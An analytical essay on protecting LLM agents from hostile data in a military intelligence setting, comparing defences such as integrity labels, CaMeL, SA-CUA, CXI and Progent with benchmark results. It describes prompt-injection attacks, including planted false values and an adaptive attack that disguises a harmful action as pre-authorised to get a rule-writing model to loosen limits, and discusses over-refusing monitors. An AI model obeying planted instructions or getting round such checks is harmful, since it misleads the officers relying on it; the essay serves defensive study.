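The agent raised the integrity level of account numbers and payment amounts it had read in files, which no fixed list of acceptable answers could cover. Garby and colleagues say the user's delegation justifies this, because someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has decided to trust the file. An analyst who tells the agent to send a drone to whatever position the phone gives is making the same decision about a file an enemy wrote.

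### Restricted answers

One way to limit the enemy's influence is to limit the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues add a type to each label in FIDES, and they rank types by how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit. In an example from the FIDES paper, a user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner has the reader answer yes or no, then uses that answer to decide whether to create the event. The answer is still untrusted, but the owners' policy can allow the agent to act on it because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. The published tests of FIDES left out the mechanism that forces answers into a fixed form, so they don't show how well this works in practice.

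A programmer can get the order of the steps wrong. In LLMbda, comparing an untrusted answer with the list and then endorsing it achieves nothing, because the comparison itself puts the program at the untrusted level. Garby and colleagues' version endorses a copy of the answer first and releases the copy only if it is on the list. The list has to be fixed in advance, because an attacker who could add to it could pass any value.

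Kravchenko and colleagues add a useful precaution by barring programs from raising a label above a ceiling that the owners declared beforehand. With a ceiling of 1 for everything from captured phones, a mistaken classifier could put a false launcher in the database but couldn't raise its label high enough for a target nomination.

The number of bits in an answer is a good measure of how much room it has for instructions, but it doesn't reliably show how much harm a lie in it can do. The table gives some examples.

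| Question put to the reader | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a launcher at the farm? | 2 | 1 |
| Which of these eight farms has the launcher? | 8 | 3 |
| Which 100-metre square of a district 20 km by 20 km? | 40,000 | about 15 |
| What does the message say, in 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000? | 10⁴⁰⁰ | about 1,329 |

The first answer is a single yes or no, the most restricted form possible, but it determines whether the army attacks the farm. An enemy who wants that attack only has to cause a false yes, which looks the same as a true one.

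Twenty yes-or-no answers in one plan let whoever wrote the phone's contents choose among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths, so the owners would need to limit the total size of the answers in a run as well as the size of each one.

Restricted answers are safe to endorse when the owners would accept every possible answer. If the drone has time to look at both the farm and the bridge, information from the phone can determine which it looks at first. A lie then wastes some time, but the drone still looks at both.

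### An expectation formed beforehand

Seip and colleagues' computer-use system, SA-CUA, checks the value itself. First, a component with no access to the value uses only trusted sources to work out what it should be, as a single value, a short list or a pattern. Ordinary software then compares the value with this expectation, without using a model. If they match, the value becomes trusted and the planner may read it.

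In one example, a user wants a software package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends termcolor. Without having seen the post, the planner lists the packages it knows that do this, and software checks whether the recommended name is among them. The system could instead ask a second model whether termcolor is the right package, but a hostile post could supply a name worded to persuade that model. For an email address, the expected values come from the user's contact book. An attacker can make this kind of check fail but can't choose which values pass. If the request is too vague to yield an expected value, such as "follow the instructions on screen", the system asks the user to be more specific.

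The table compares SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, the earlier defence by Foerster and colleagues. All three used Qwen3.8-27B for planning. An attack counts as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

| Measure | Unprotected | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with planted instructions: completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| The same tasks: attacks that succeeded | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
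| Tasks with a planted false value: completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| The same tasks: attacks that succeeded | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| General computer tasks, no attack: completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Website tasks, no attack: completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

The paper's headline result, the difference between 86.2% and 18.5%, compares two defended agents. The rows for false values are closer to the problem of the phone. SA-CUA never adopted a planted value. It didn't complete the task in roughly half of the runs, but those failures were harmless. The last two rows show the drawback of refusing to act on information that nothing else can confirm. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets some condition when the seller's description is the only evidence that it does.

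An army that already expects a launcher at a farm learns little from data on a captured phone that places it there. If the army has a list of k equally likely farms, a match provides at most log₂ k bits of information, and a check against the list will always reject a message naming a farm that no analyst had listed. Lee's lost order was valuable because it contained information about his army's positions that Union commanders didn't already have, so a check that accepted only expected positions would have rejected it.

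An enemy can also guess the expectation that material is checked against. Guessing it doesn't help SA-CUA's attacker, because supplying the right email address does no harm. In war, however, what the other side expects may be false, and deceivers write their lies to fit it. The letters in Operation Mincemeat would have passed a check against Hitler's fear of an attack on the Balkans.

A more promising approach is to work out what else should be true if the message is true, as McClellan did when he sent out his cavalry. If a launcher is at the farm, a heavy vehicle must have got there, so there may be tracks on the road or a shape under the trees in last night's satellite image. Analysts can decide what such evidence would look like before they read any message. They then use the phone only to choose where to look, not to decide what counts as a launcher.

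Checking hostile material against secret evidence can reveal the secrets. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) sets a condition called transparent endorsement, under which secrets must not influence which value a system endorses or whether it endorses one at all. An army's best checks would break this condition. If it compared every position on captured phones with secret satellite images and sent drones only to the positions that matched, an enemy could plant the positions of ten camouflaged launchers and learn which ones the satellites can see by watching where the drones go. The army could make this inference less reliable by also sending drones to some positions that don't match, but this would use extra flights.

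### Corroboration

Analysts often have neither an expectation nor a trusted image, only several doubtful reports that agree. The usual way to combine them is Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

odds after the reports = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂

Suppose the chance of a launcher at a farm is 5% before any report, or odds of 1 to 19. A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is to appear if the launcher is there than if it isn't. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 6, two independent reports raise the odds to 36 to 19, a chance of about 65%. If one adversary wrote both reports, and the second was certain to follow the first, the second adds nothing and the odds are only 6 to 19, a chance of 24%.

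The invented thresholds used earlier were one in ten for the drone flight and nine in ten for the nomination, so 24% is enough for the flight, but 65% is too low for the nomination. Three independent reports would give 92%, which is enough for both.

In practice nobody knows whether the reports are independent, and even a small doubt is expensive. Suppose that each report has a 60% chance of appearing if the launcher is there and a 10% chance if it isn't. Let q be the chance, judged before any report arrives, that one person controls both sources, so that they appear together or not at all. The combined likelihood ratio is

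LR = (0.36(1 − q) + 0.6q) / (0.01(1 − q) + 0.1q)

| Chance that one person controls both sources | Chance of a launcher after two reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 24% |

A one-in-ten chance that the two reports share an author removes a third of what the second report had added. The loss is this large because two false reports rarely appear together by accident, so when they do, a common author is a likely explanation.

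Even 24% may be too high, because it was calculated as if the adversary's message were ordinary evidence. If the enemy plants stories mainly about empty farms, a report is more likely where there is no launcher. With a likelihood ratio of one half, the message would lower the chance of a launcher from 5% to under 3%.

These calculations govern belief, and the integrity level needs a separate argument. Suppose a system uses an answer only if sources x and y give it independently. An enemy who controls just one of them can't get a false answer through, so the agreed answer deserves the level of the more trusted source:

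il(agreed answer) = max(il(x), il(y))

For the phone and a public post this gives max(0, 0) = 0, and the result would be the same if a thousand posts agreed. Corroboration among sources that an enemy could have written can make a claim very probable without raising its level. If a friendly patrol reports the launcher at level 1, the agreed answer is at level 1. The patrol used the phone to decide where to look, but its report would have had that level without the phone.

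The patrol must also have seen the launcher for itself. If it only repeated what it had read in a post, the formula doesn't apply, because x and y are the same source.

### An officer's approval

When no automatic check is adequate, system designers usually ask a person to approve the information. Whatever law and policy require about who may approve an attack, that approval also acts as an endorsement, which raises the information's integrity level. In Jiang and colleagues' memory system, the person sees the exact value, the original instruction and the source. An officer using such a system would see the grid reference, the analyst's question about launchers and the words "captured phone", which is a much better basis for a decision than a button marked "continue".

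By the standard of robustness, though, an officer's approval is an odd check. Seip and colleagues rejected the idea of asking a second model because a hostile value can contain arguments for accepting it, and those arguments can also sway an officer. Officers won't obey a planted order, but they may believe a planted story. The agent can make this worse if it reads the phone and then writes a recommendation, because the enemy's message may have influenced the agent's case for approving it.

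Costa and colleagues and Seip and colleagues both warn that people who face repeated requests start approving them without looking. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports evidence of something similar from over 25 million browser security warnings. Users clicked past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about 33% of Firefox's. Many such warnings are false alarms, so clicking past one is often reasonable. The gap suggests that the design of the request can matter as much as the person's patience, although the browsers had different users.

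People also defer to machines when better evidence is in front of them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without one. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

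Although the laboratory subjects were students rather than officers, trained crews have made similar mistakes. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. According to the British inquiry, the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training hadn't focused on spotting false alarms.

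An approval can be treated with the same arithmetic as any other report. In an invented example, an attentive officer approves 95% of true messages and 20% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, so approval raises the chance that a message is true from 24% to 60%. A tired officer who approves 95% of true messages and 80% of false ones raises it only to 27%. The software would record the same approval and assign the same integrity level in both cases.

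More approvers don't necessarily help. Jiang and colleagues also store approvals in a shared memory, so that once enough users have accepted an entry for a particular tool, later users can skip the check. The paper proves, under stated assumptions, that poisoned entries become less likely to get through as the community grows, and in tests with up to 90 agents no directly planted entry got through. But ten officers who read the same forged message are all relying on one source, and a forgery that deceives the first may deceive the rest.

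Kolluri and colleagues' planner allows endorsing a whole document at once. This would reduce fatigue, but no officer can check a phone with thousands of messages in one go.

A better arrangement would be for the officer to look at a recent image of the farm and write down what is there before learning what was on the phone or what the agent answered. Software would then compare the officer's answer with the agent's. This follows Seip and colleagues' pattern, with a person forming the expectation, which neither the enemy's message nor the agent's recommendation can influence. The check takes more of the officer's time than a click, and it needs a recent image.

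### What could rise from the phone

Much of the difficulty disappears if the database records facts about the phone separately from claims about the world. A message that places a launcher at a farm may be a lie, but software can still confirm that the phone contains a message with the farm's grid reference by searching an unaltered copy. The enemy chose which reference to put there but can't make the record of its presence false.

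| Fact | Suitable check | Highest proper level |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers took this phone from a prisoner, and the copy is unaltered | The soldiers' record and the copy's hash | 2 |
| The phone contains this grid reference | A certified program that finds the exact digits | 2, as a fact about the phone |
| The drone may look at this place | The reference is well formed and inside the district, and an analyst has already decided to look at such places | 1, for the drone tasking only |
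| There is a launcher at the farm | An image or patrol report, judged without the phone's claim | The level of the image or report |
| The sender was honest, or the reader's summary is fair | None that the enemy couldn't influence | 0 |

The second row is safe only if it keeps the words "the phone contains". If a clerk or an agent shortens the record to "launcher at the farm", an enemy's claim reaches level 2 without anyone checking whether it is true. A separate source field that the software requires would be safer than a sentence that people can trim. The record should also hold only the digits and a pointer to the message, since the message's text could contain an instruction to the next agent that reads it.

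In the third row, the analyst knowingly gives the enemy some influence, because whoever wrote the message can choose where the drone looks within the limits the analyst set. Allowing one flight per phone would keep the harm from a lie small, and a 24% chance of finding a launcher makes the flight worthwhile. The approval should cover only this flight.

The phone's contents are never grounds for raising the level of the most important claim, that there is a launcher at the farm. If the drone photographs a launcher, the database entry is based on the photograph, and a nomination would need a source at level 2, such as an image that certified analysts have examined. The message stays at level 0 even though it turned out to be right. If the drone finds an empty yard, the message may still have been true when it was written.

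A photograph from the army's own drone can mislead as well. Armies have long built dummy tanks and guns for the other side to photograph, and an enemy who expects the army to send a drone to the farm because of the phone can leave a dummy launcher there. The image's integrity level means nobody tampered with the picture between the camera and the analyst, but the launcher in it may still be a dummy.

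## Which actions integrity labels can govern

A level-0 message can justify a drone flight without justifying an attack, and a rule about what the agent may read can't distinguish the two actions. The agent's owners also need a rule about what it may do with what it has read, which has to depend on how much damage a wrong action would cause.

### A threshold for each part of an action

Biba's no-write-up rule compares only the agent's integrity level with the object's. This is too coarse when an analyst decides that a drone should fly but its destination comes from a captured phone. A finer rule treats the parts of a tool call separately.

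Let c be the choice, meaning the decision to make this call at this time. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the protected arguments, the ones where a wrong value would change what the call does. The level il(c) is that of the least trusted thing that influenced the decision, and il(xᵢ) is the same for argument xᵢ. For each tool, the owners set a threshold θ₀ for the choice and a threshold θᵢ for each protected argument. The monitor allows the call only if

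il(c) ≥ θ₀ and il(xᵢ) ≥ θᵢ for every i

Biba's no-write-up rule is a special case of this condition. If the choice and all the arguments have the agent's own level, il(s), and every threshold equals the object's level, il(o), the condition becomes il(s) ≥ il(o).

The owners can set a threshold for each part of the call by asking what an enemy who controlled only that part could do. An enemy who could choose any destination for a drone might send it over a neutral country. If the software rejects every destination outside the district, the enemy can only waste a flight, so a simple check is enough to raise the phone's grid reference to level 1. The flight's height and route still have to come from a level-1 source. A mission name that no person or program acts on needs no protection.

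The choice needs its own threshold because a normally harmless call can do harm at the wrong time or if the agent repeats it. One flight to the farm does little harm, but fifty would keep every drone in the district busy.

### Five actions

The table applies the rule to the example and adds a cyber operation. The numbers in brackets are the thresholds for the choice and the protected arguments.

| Action | Who may choose it | What may come from hostile text | Check needed |
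|---|---|---|---|
| Draft summary (0) | Any agent, even after reading the phone | All of the text | Software adds the source and an "unverified" mark that the agent can't remove |
| Database entry (1) | An agent or clerk at level 1 or above | A quoted message, kept in its own field as a claim | A photograph or patrol report at level 1 for the position |
| Drone tasking (1) | An analyst, who may approve a kind of flight in advance | The destination | The reference is well formed, inside the district and within the agreed number of flights |
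| Target nomination (2) | An officer or agent at level 2, on level-2 evidence | Only a pointer to the message, as background | Certified analysts identify the launcher and its position without using the message |
| Cyber operation that disables a machine (2) | An officer | Nothing that picks the machine, the command or the moment | The machine is on a list made beforehand, and software confirms its identity and the command's exact effect |

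The drone row depends on the analyst's advance approval. Without that approval, a flight prompted by the phone would be a level-0 choice, and the monitor would block it.

The phone still influences the nomination, because without it nobody would have photographed the farm. Strict tracking would therefore give the photograph level 0 and block the nomination permanently. The owners have to accept that the enemy can affect which places analysts examine, and rely on the analysts to judge what is there.

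The cyber operation is the hardest to protect. An agent inside an adversary's network, like the one the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE, identifies machines from names and files that the adversary wrote. The adversary could give a hospital's server the name of a missile controller. A list of addresses made beforehand helps, but the adversary can move an address to another machine after the officer has approved the list. The software therefore has to identify the machine just before the command runs. If all the evidence for the machine's identity comes from the adversary's network, no label can justify the operation, and an officer who goes ahead risks hitting the wrong machine.

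### Context-to-Execution Integrity

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that applies a similar rule just before a tool runs. For example, an agent that repairs software may use a log of failed tests to find the broken file, but the log's contents shouldn't determine which command runs on the live database, mark a change as approved or trigger a second attempt. Santos-Grueiro uses the term "authority laundering" for cases where text that should serve only as evidence controls an action.

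For a drone tasking, the checks would run as follows:

1. The software turns the proposed call into a fixed record, called a manifest, which includes the tool, the arguments and the current state of the data they refer to.
2. It checks where each protected argument got its authority. The phone's grid reference may fill the destination field only if trusted code has validated it and issued a release for that field.
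3. If an argument is something the tool will interpret, such as a program or a database command, the software works out what it would do and checks that effect.
4. It checks that the call itself has permission to happen, including how often and in what order.
5. It uses up that permission, so that nothing can reuse it, and then runs the tool. Any change to the call after the checks would no longer match the manifest, and the software would refuse it.

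CXI records what influenced a value as well as where its characters came from. The name of the drone tool comes from the army's own list of tools, but if a planted note led the agent to pick it, CXI treats the choice as untrusted.

Releasing a value for a single field is safer than relying on numbered levels alone. Once somebody raises the grid reference to level 1, a monitor that checks only levels would accept it in any level-1 field, including the position in a database entry. A CXI release for the drone's destination is valid only for that field.

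Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 coding tasks. No unauthorised argument, effect or call got through, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output and 61 because nothing authorised the proposed effect. In the other 35, CXI approved the action and it ran, but the task still failed.

When four models wrote 240 actions freely, 45 of the actions had an argument without proper authority and 16 were calls that should not have happened. In another set of 192 cases, checking only the form of a call let an unauthorised action run every time.

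The result of zero escapes offers limited reassurance, because Santos-Grueiro counts an escape only when an action runs without the authority that the policy requires. If the enemy's grid reference is false but well formed, and the trusted code accepts it, the flight is authorised, so it does not count as an escape. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the guarantee does not cover the quality of the checks or of the work.

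The policies also take work. One audit covered 24 tools with 149 fields, 85 of which needed protection. The first version of the policies had 18 faults, half of them serious, such as text fields that were too broad and approvals written in ordinary prose. A military network would have far more tools, and each would need someone who understood what every field could do.

The evidence is weaker for closed commercial models that customers reach over a network, such as those on the Pentagon's portal. With these models, the software can only control and record what it sends in each request, whereas with downloadable weights it can keep hostile text away from the model while the model writes a protected field.

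### Progent and the adaptive test

Progent, a system from 2025, checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what values, but it doesn't track where those values came from. For example, a rule might allow the drone tool only for destinations inside the district, whether the reference came from the analyst or the phone. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent without rebuilding it. In tests by Progent's creators, it cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%.

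A language model writes Progent's rules and can loosen them during a task, so an attacker can try to manipulate it into doing so. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reported a test of this weakness. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, served as the agent and also wrote the rules. The agent attempted eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, with each task paired with every planted attack for that setting.

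The researchers ran a standard attack first with no defence and then with Progent. In their adaptive attack, they presented the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it. They repeated everything three times, and the table gives the averages.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded: no defence / Progent / Progent with adaptive attack | Tasks completed, in the same order |
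|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% / 1.9% / 3.7% | 31.9% / 31.9% / 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% / 10.8% / 4.2% | 47.5% / 20.8% / 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0% / 0% / 0% | 56.3% / 28.5% / 27.1% |
| Average | 25.8% / 4.2% / 2.6% | 45.2% / 27.1% / 25.8% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. But with Progent, the agent completed only slightly more than half as many tasks and made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

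The workspace results don't show whether Progent protects anything, because the attacks failed there even without it. The weak model mostly answered the user's question and ignored the planted order. Excluding workspace, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. On banking tasks, the adaptive attack did slightly better than the standard one. *Adaptive Evaluation* says the difference is within one standard deviation, but the 1.8-point gap is larger than both standard deviations it reports (0.7 and 1.3).

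The researchers acknowledge that they used one weak model, few tasks and one style of adaptive attack, and that they left out the travel setting because the model got stuck in long loops. The three repeats add little, since they used the same tasks and attacks with settings meant to make the model's output repeatable. The researchers suspect that the polite disguise also made the order less persuasive to the agent, so the low figure may partly reflect a weak attack. They didn't try attacks that use a model's internal workings to find effective wording, or attacks that stay within the actions Progent allows. Their company, LaunchSafe, is building products on this kind of defence.

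*Adaptive Evaluation* asks whether a system like Progent could also track where a tool call's arguments came from. Software with access only to a tool's inputs and outputs can't trace how the model turned a hostile message into a grid reference. It would have to treat the reference as influenced by everything the agent had read, as the simple taint-tracking loop does.

### An enemy who wants nothing to happen

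Attacks that stay within the permitted actions are a serious concern in war, because an enemy can gain a lot even if the agent never breaks a rule. The launcher's owner, for example, only needs the agent to ignore the farm. Thresholds apply only to tool calls, so they can't prevent the agent from doing nothing.

The enemy could plant a note that makes the agent leave out the launcher or write its position in a form that fails the format check. The invented figures used earlier show how much harm this could do. If there is a 24% chance that the launcher is there, and a real find is worth nine wasted flights, never flying loses an average benefit worth 0.24 × 9 = 2.16 wasted flights, while flying wastes an average of 0.76 flights. A monitor that refuses the flight for safety's sake therefore does almost three times as much harm as it prevents.

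A partial remedy is to treat a claim of absence as an action. "No launcher in this district" is a database entry that other people will rely on, so it needs level-1 evidence, just as "launcher at the farm" does. The agent may still record that it searched the phone and found nothing, because that is a claim about the search and doesn't settle whether the district has a launcher.

The owners can also schedule some actions that hostile text can't cancel. Ordinary software can send a drone over the main roads every morning, check that the agent opened every file, and alert an officer if a phone has produced no result by a deadline. Information from the phone may add a flight to the schedule but never remove one. These measures wouldn't reveal what the agent left out of its summary, but they would give the army another chance to find the launcher.

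Warnings need a low threshold. If a captured phone mentions an attack on a checkpoint tonight, the agent should be able to alert a duty officer even at level 0, since a false alarm takes up a few minutes. The enemy can abuse this by triggering false alarms until the officer stops reading them, so the owners need to limit how many one source can raise.

### False leads and false targets

A false lead can also draw a drone away from something that matters. The earlier one-in-ten threshold for tasking a drone came from weighing a benefit of 9 against a harm of 1, but a wasted flight does so little harm only while other drones are free. If the district's last drone would have to leave a bridge unwatched, the harm might be 5. The agent would then need a 36% chance that the lead is true, so the 24% that justified the flight in the morning would no longer be enough.

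The integrity level required for a choice should therefore depend on what the army has left. In a simple version, an agent can send one of four drones at a time to follow leads from captured material, and an analyst must decide whether to send the others. An enemy who plants a hundred false positions can then tie up at most a quarter of the drones. CXI's permissions could enforce this limit, because each one covers a set number of calls and software uses it up. The limit has to be in the software because, as Davidovic points out, much of the appeal of agents is that they can redirect sensors without going back to an operator.

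A permitted action can also hit the wrong target even though every label on it is correct. An officer approves a nomination for "Farm 12", and the name has level 2 because the officer typed it. But the software looks up the farm's position in a public map that anyone can edit, and an enemy has moved the marker to a school. The weapon would then use a position from level 0. The protected argument must therefore be the final grid reference, and the officer should see it on a trusted map before approving it. CXI handles this case by checking the value that the tool will use and locking it in the manifest.

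### Queries that reveal what the agent knows

A query can also do harm. If the agent reads the phone and then searches the public web for launchers near the farm, whoever runs the search service or the websites may learn what the army is looking for. An enemy could put up a page about the farm that no ordinary person would look for and watch for visitors.

Integrity labels permit this search because a search request is a message to an untrusted website, and Biba's rules let a trusted program write to an untrusted place. The secrecy label has to stop it. The phone is Secret, so a request that depends on its contents is also Secret, and the no-write-down rule forbids sending it to a public site. *Adaptive Evaluation* found that most of the defences it compared are better at blocking harmful actions than at preventing leaks. CaMeL's developers showed two ways to leak information from it, one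 of which uses errors that an attacker provokes.

An intelligence agency can't give up searching public sources, so its requests have to reveal less. If the agency downloads every recent post about the whole district each night and searches its own copy, its requests reveal its interest in the district but not which farm it suspects. This is expensive, and it won't work for sites that allow only narrow searches. The agency could also use an unclassified agent that searches without ever receiving anything from the phone.

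The drone has the same problem, since a flight over the farm shows the people there that somebody is interested. A secrecy rule that forbade all such signals would ground every drone, so an officer has to decide how much to reveal.

### A summary that misleads an officer

The draft summary has the lowest threshold in the table, yet it may do the most harm. If it describes the farm as a busy launch site, an officer may read it and nominate the farm. The monitor records the level-0 file and the officer's level-2 decision, but no link between them. *Adaptive Evaluation* lists misleading text among the harms that control over actions can't prevent, and CaMeL's developers explicitly stated that preventing it was not one of their goals.

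CXI allows hostile text in comments and reports as long as no tool acts on it. If the text later reaches another agent or program that can act, CXI treats it as hostile again. People carry no labels, so the protection ends when a person reads the text.

The army could protect the form the officer fills in. The nomination software could require a level-2 source for the launcher's identity and position, and reject a form that cites only the agent's summary. An officer who had read the summary might still see a launcher in a blurred shape, but the requirement would at least ensure that somebody consulted other evidence.

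### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta proposed a much simpler rule for agents, the Agents Rule of Two. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

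An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, with a person's approval or some other reliable check. The rule needs no labels, and a manager can apply it to a list of agents in an afternoon. It works well against the theft of private data, for which an attacker usually needs all three.

The agent in the example has all three, since it reads a hostile phone, the phone's contents are Secret and it can send a drone. The rule therefore requires supervision, but it doesn't distinguish a drone flight from a target nomination. It would also require supervision for nearly every other useful military agent.

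Removing one property doesn't always make the agent safe. An agent that can't act can still write a misleading summary, and Meta acknowledged that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers. Willison, who proposed the planner and the quarantined reader, objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without private data. An agent that reads only public posts and edits a public map of minefields has no private data, but a false post could make it mark a mined road as clear.

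### US policy on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It concerns who makes a decision, while integrity labels record what information the decision is based on. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find and rank the targets.

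The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticized the interchangeable use of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare". It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would also write the human-judgment requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

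The 2023 text applies to very little of the action table. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover the summary, the database or the drone that photographs the farm. It also excludes cyber capabilities, even ones that could disable a hospital's server. That leaves the target nomination, and an agent that only proposes targets to an officer is arguably not a weapon system either. Other rules, including the law of war, still apply to all of these.

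CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that leads from data to a strike as a weapon system. An intelligence agent would then fall under the directive, which requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" and counts decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure. Testers would have to prepare phones to deceive a nomination agent. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, a substantial change in the enemy's expected countermeasures also triggers a new review.

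The directive also recognises that refusing to act can do harm, and says that minimising failures doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". But a weapon that can't finish an attack within the limits its commander intended must stop or ask an operator. That default is right for a weapon but would work poorly for an agent that is supposed to give warnings, because an enemy could silence the agent by confusing it.

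The directive doesn't require an operator to base the choice of target on evidence that the enemy couldn't have written. An officer could nominate the farm after reading only the agent's summary, and the weapon that struck it would still be semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. An integrity threshold on the nomination would close that gap. It couldn't replace the officer's judgment, since evidence of a genuine launcher beside a full school would pass every integrity check.

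An enemy may even want a mistaken attack on a family's farm. According to Senator Gallego's office, the senator asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents so that allies would withdraw permission for US bases and flights. If allies did so, the harm from a false target nomination would include the loss of a base, which is a reason to keep the threshold for nominations at the highest level.

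The Pentagon is moving quickly. Davidovic quotes its AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In the same month, its innovation unit offered a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planning for a separate autonomous warfare command was under way by December. Although plain language makes it easier for a commander to give a drone orders, software then has more trouble telling which words in the context came from the commander.

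### Official guidance on agents

NSPM-11 also covers AI that isn't part of a weapon. The White House told agencies to test their AI systems and assure their "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability". It ordered a joint strategy with baseline security practices by 3 October, and a classified annex. The memorandum doesn't define integrity or specify what an agent may do after it has read hostile material. The strategy or the annex may do so. A classified rule might be sensible, since an enemy who knew the exact limit on flights per phone could plan around it.

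Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one databases have for SQL injection. It advised designers to rely on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. CXI and Progent follow that approach. The advice is for organisations in general, so an army that adopts it must still decide which facts could justify adding a farm to its target list.
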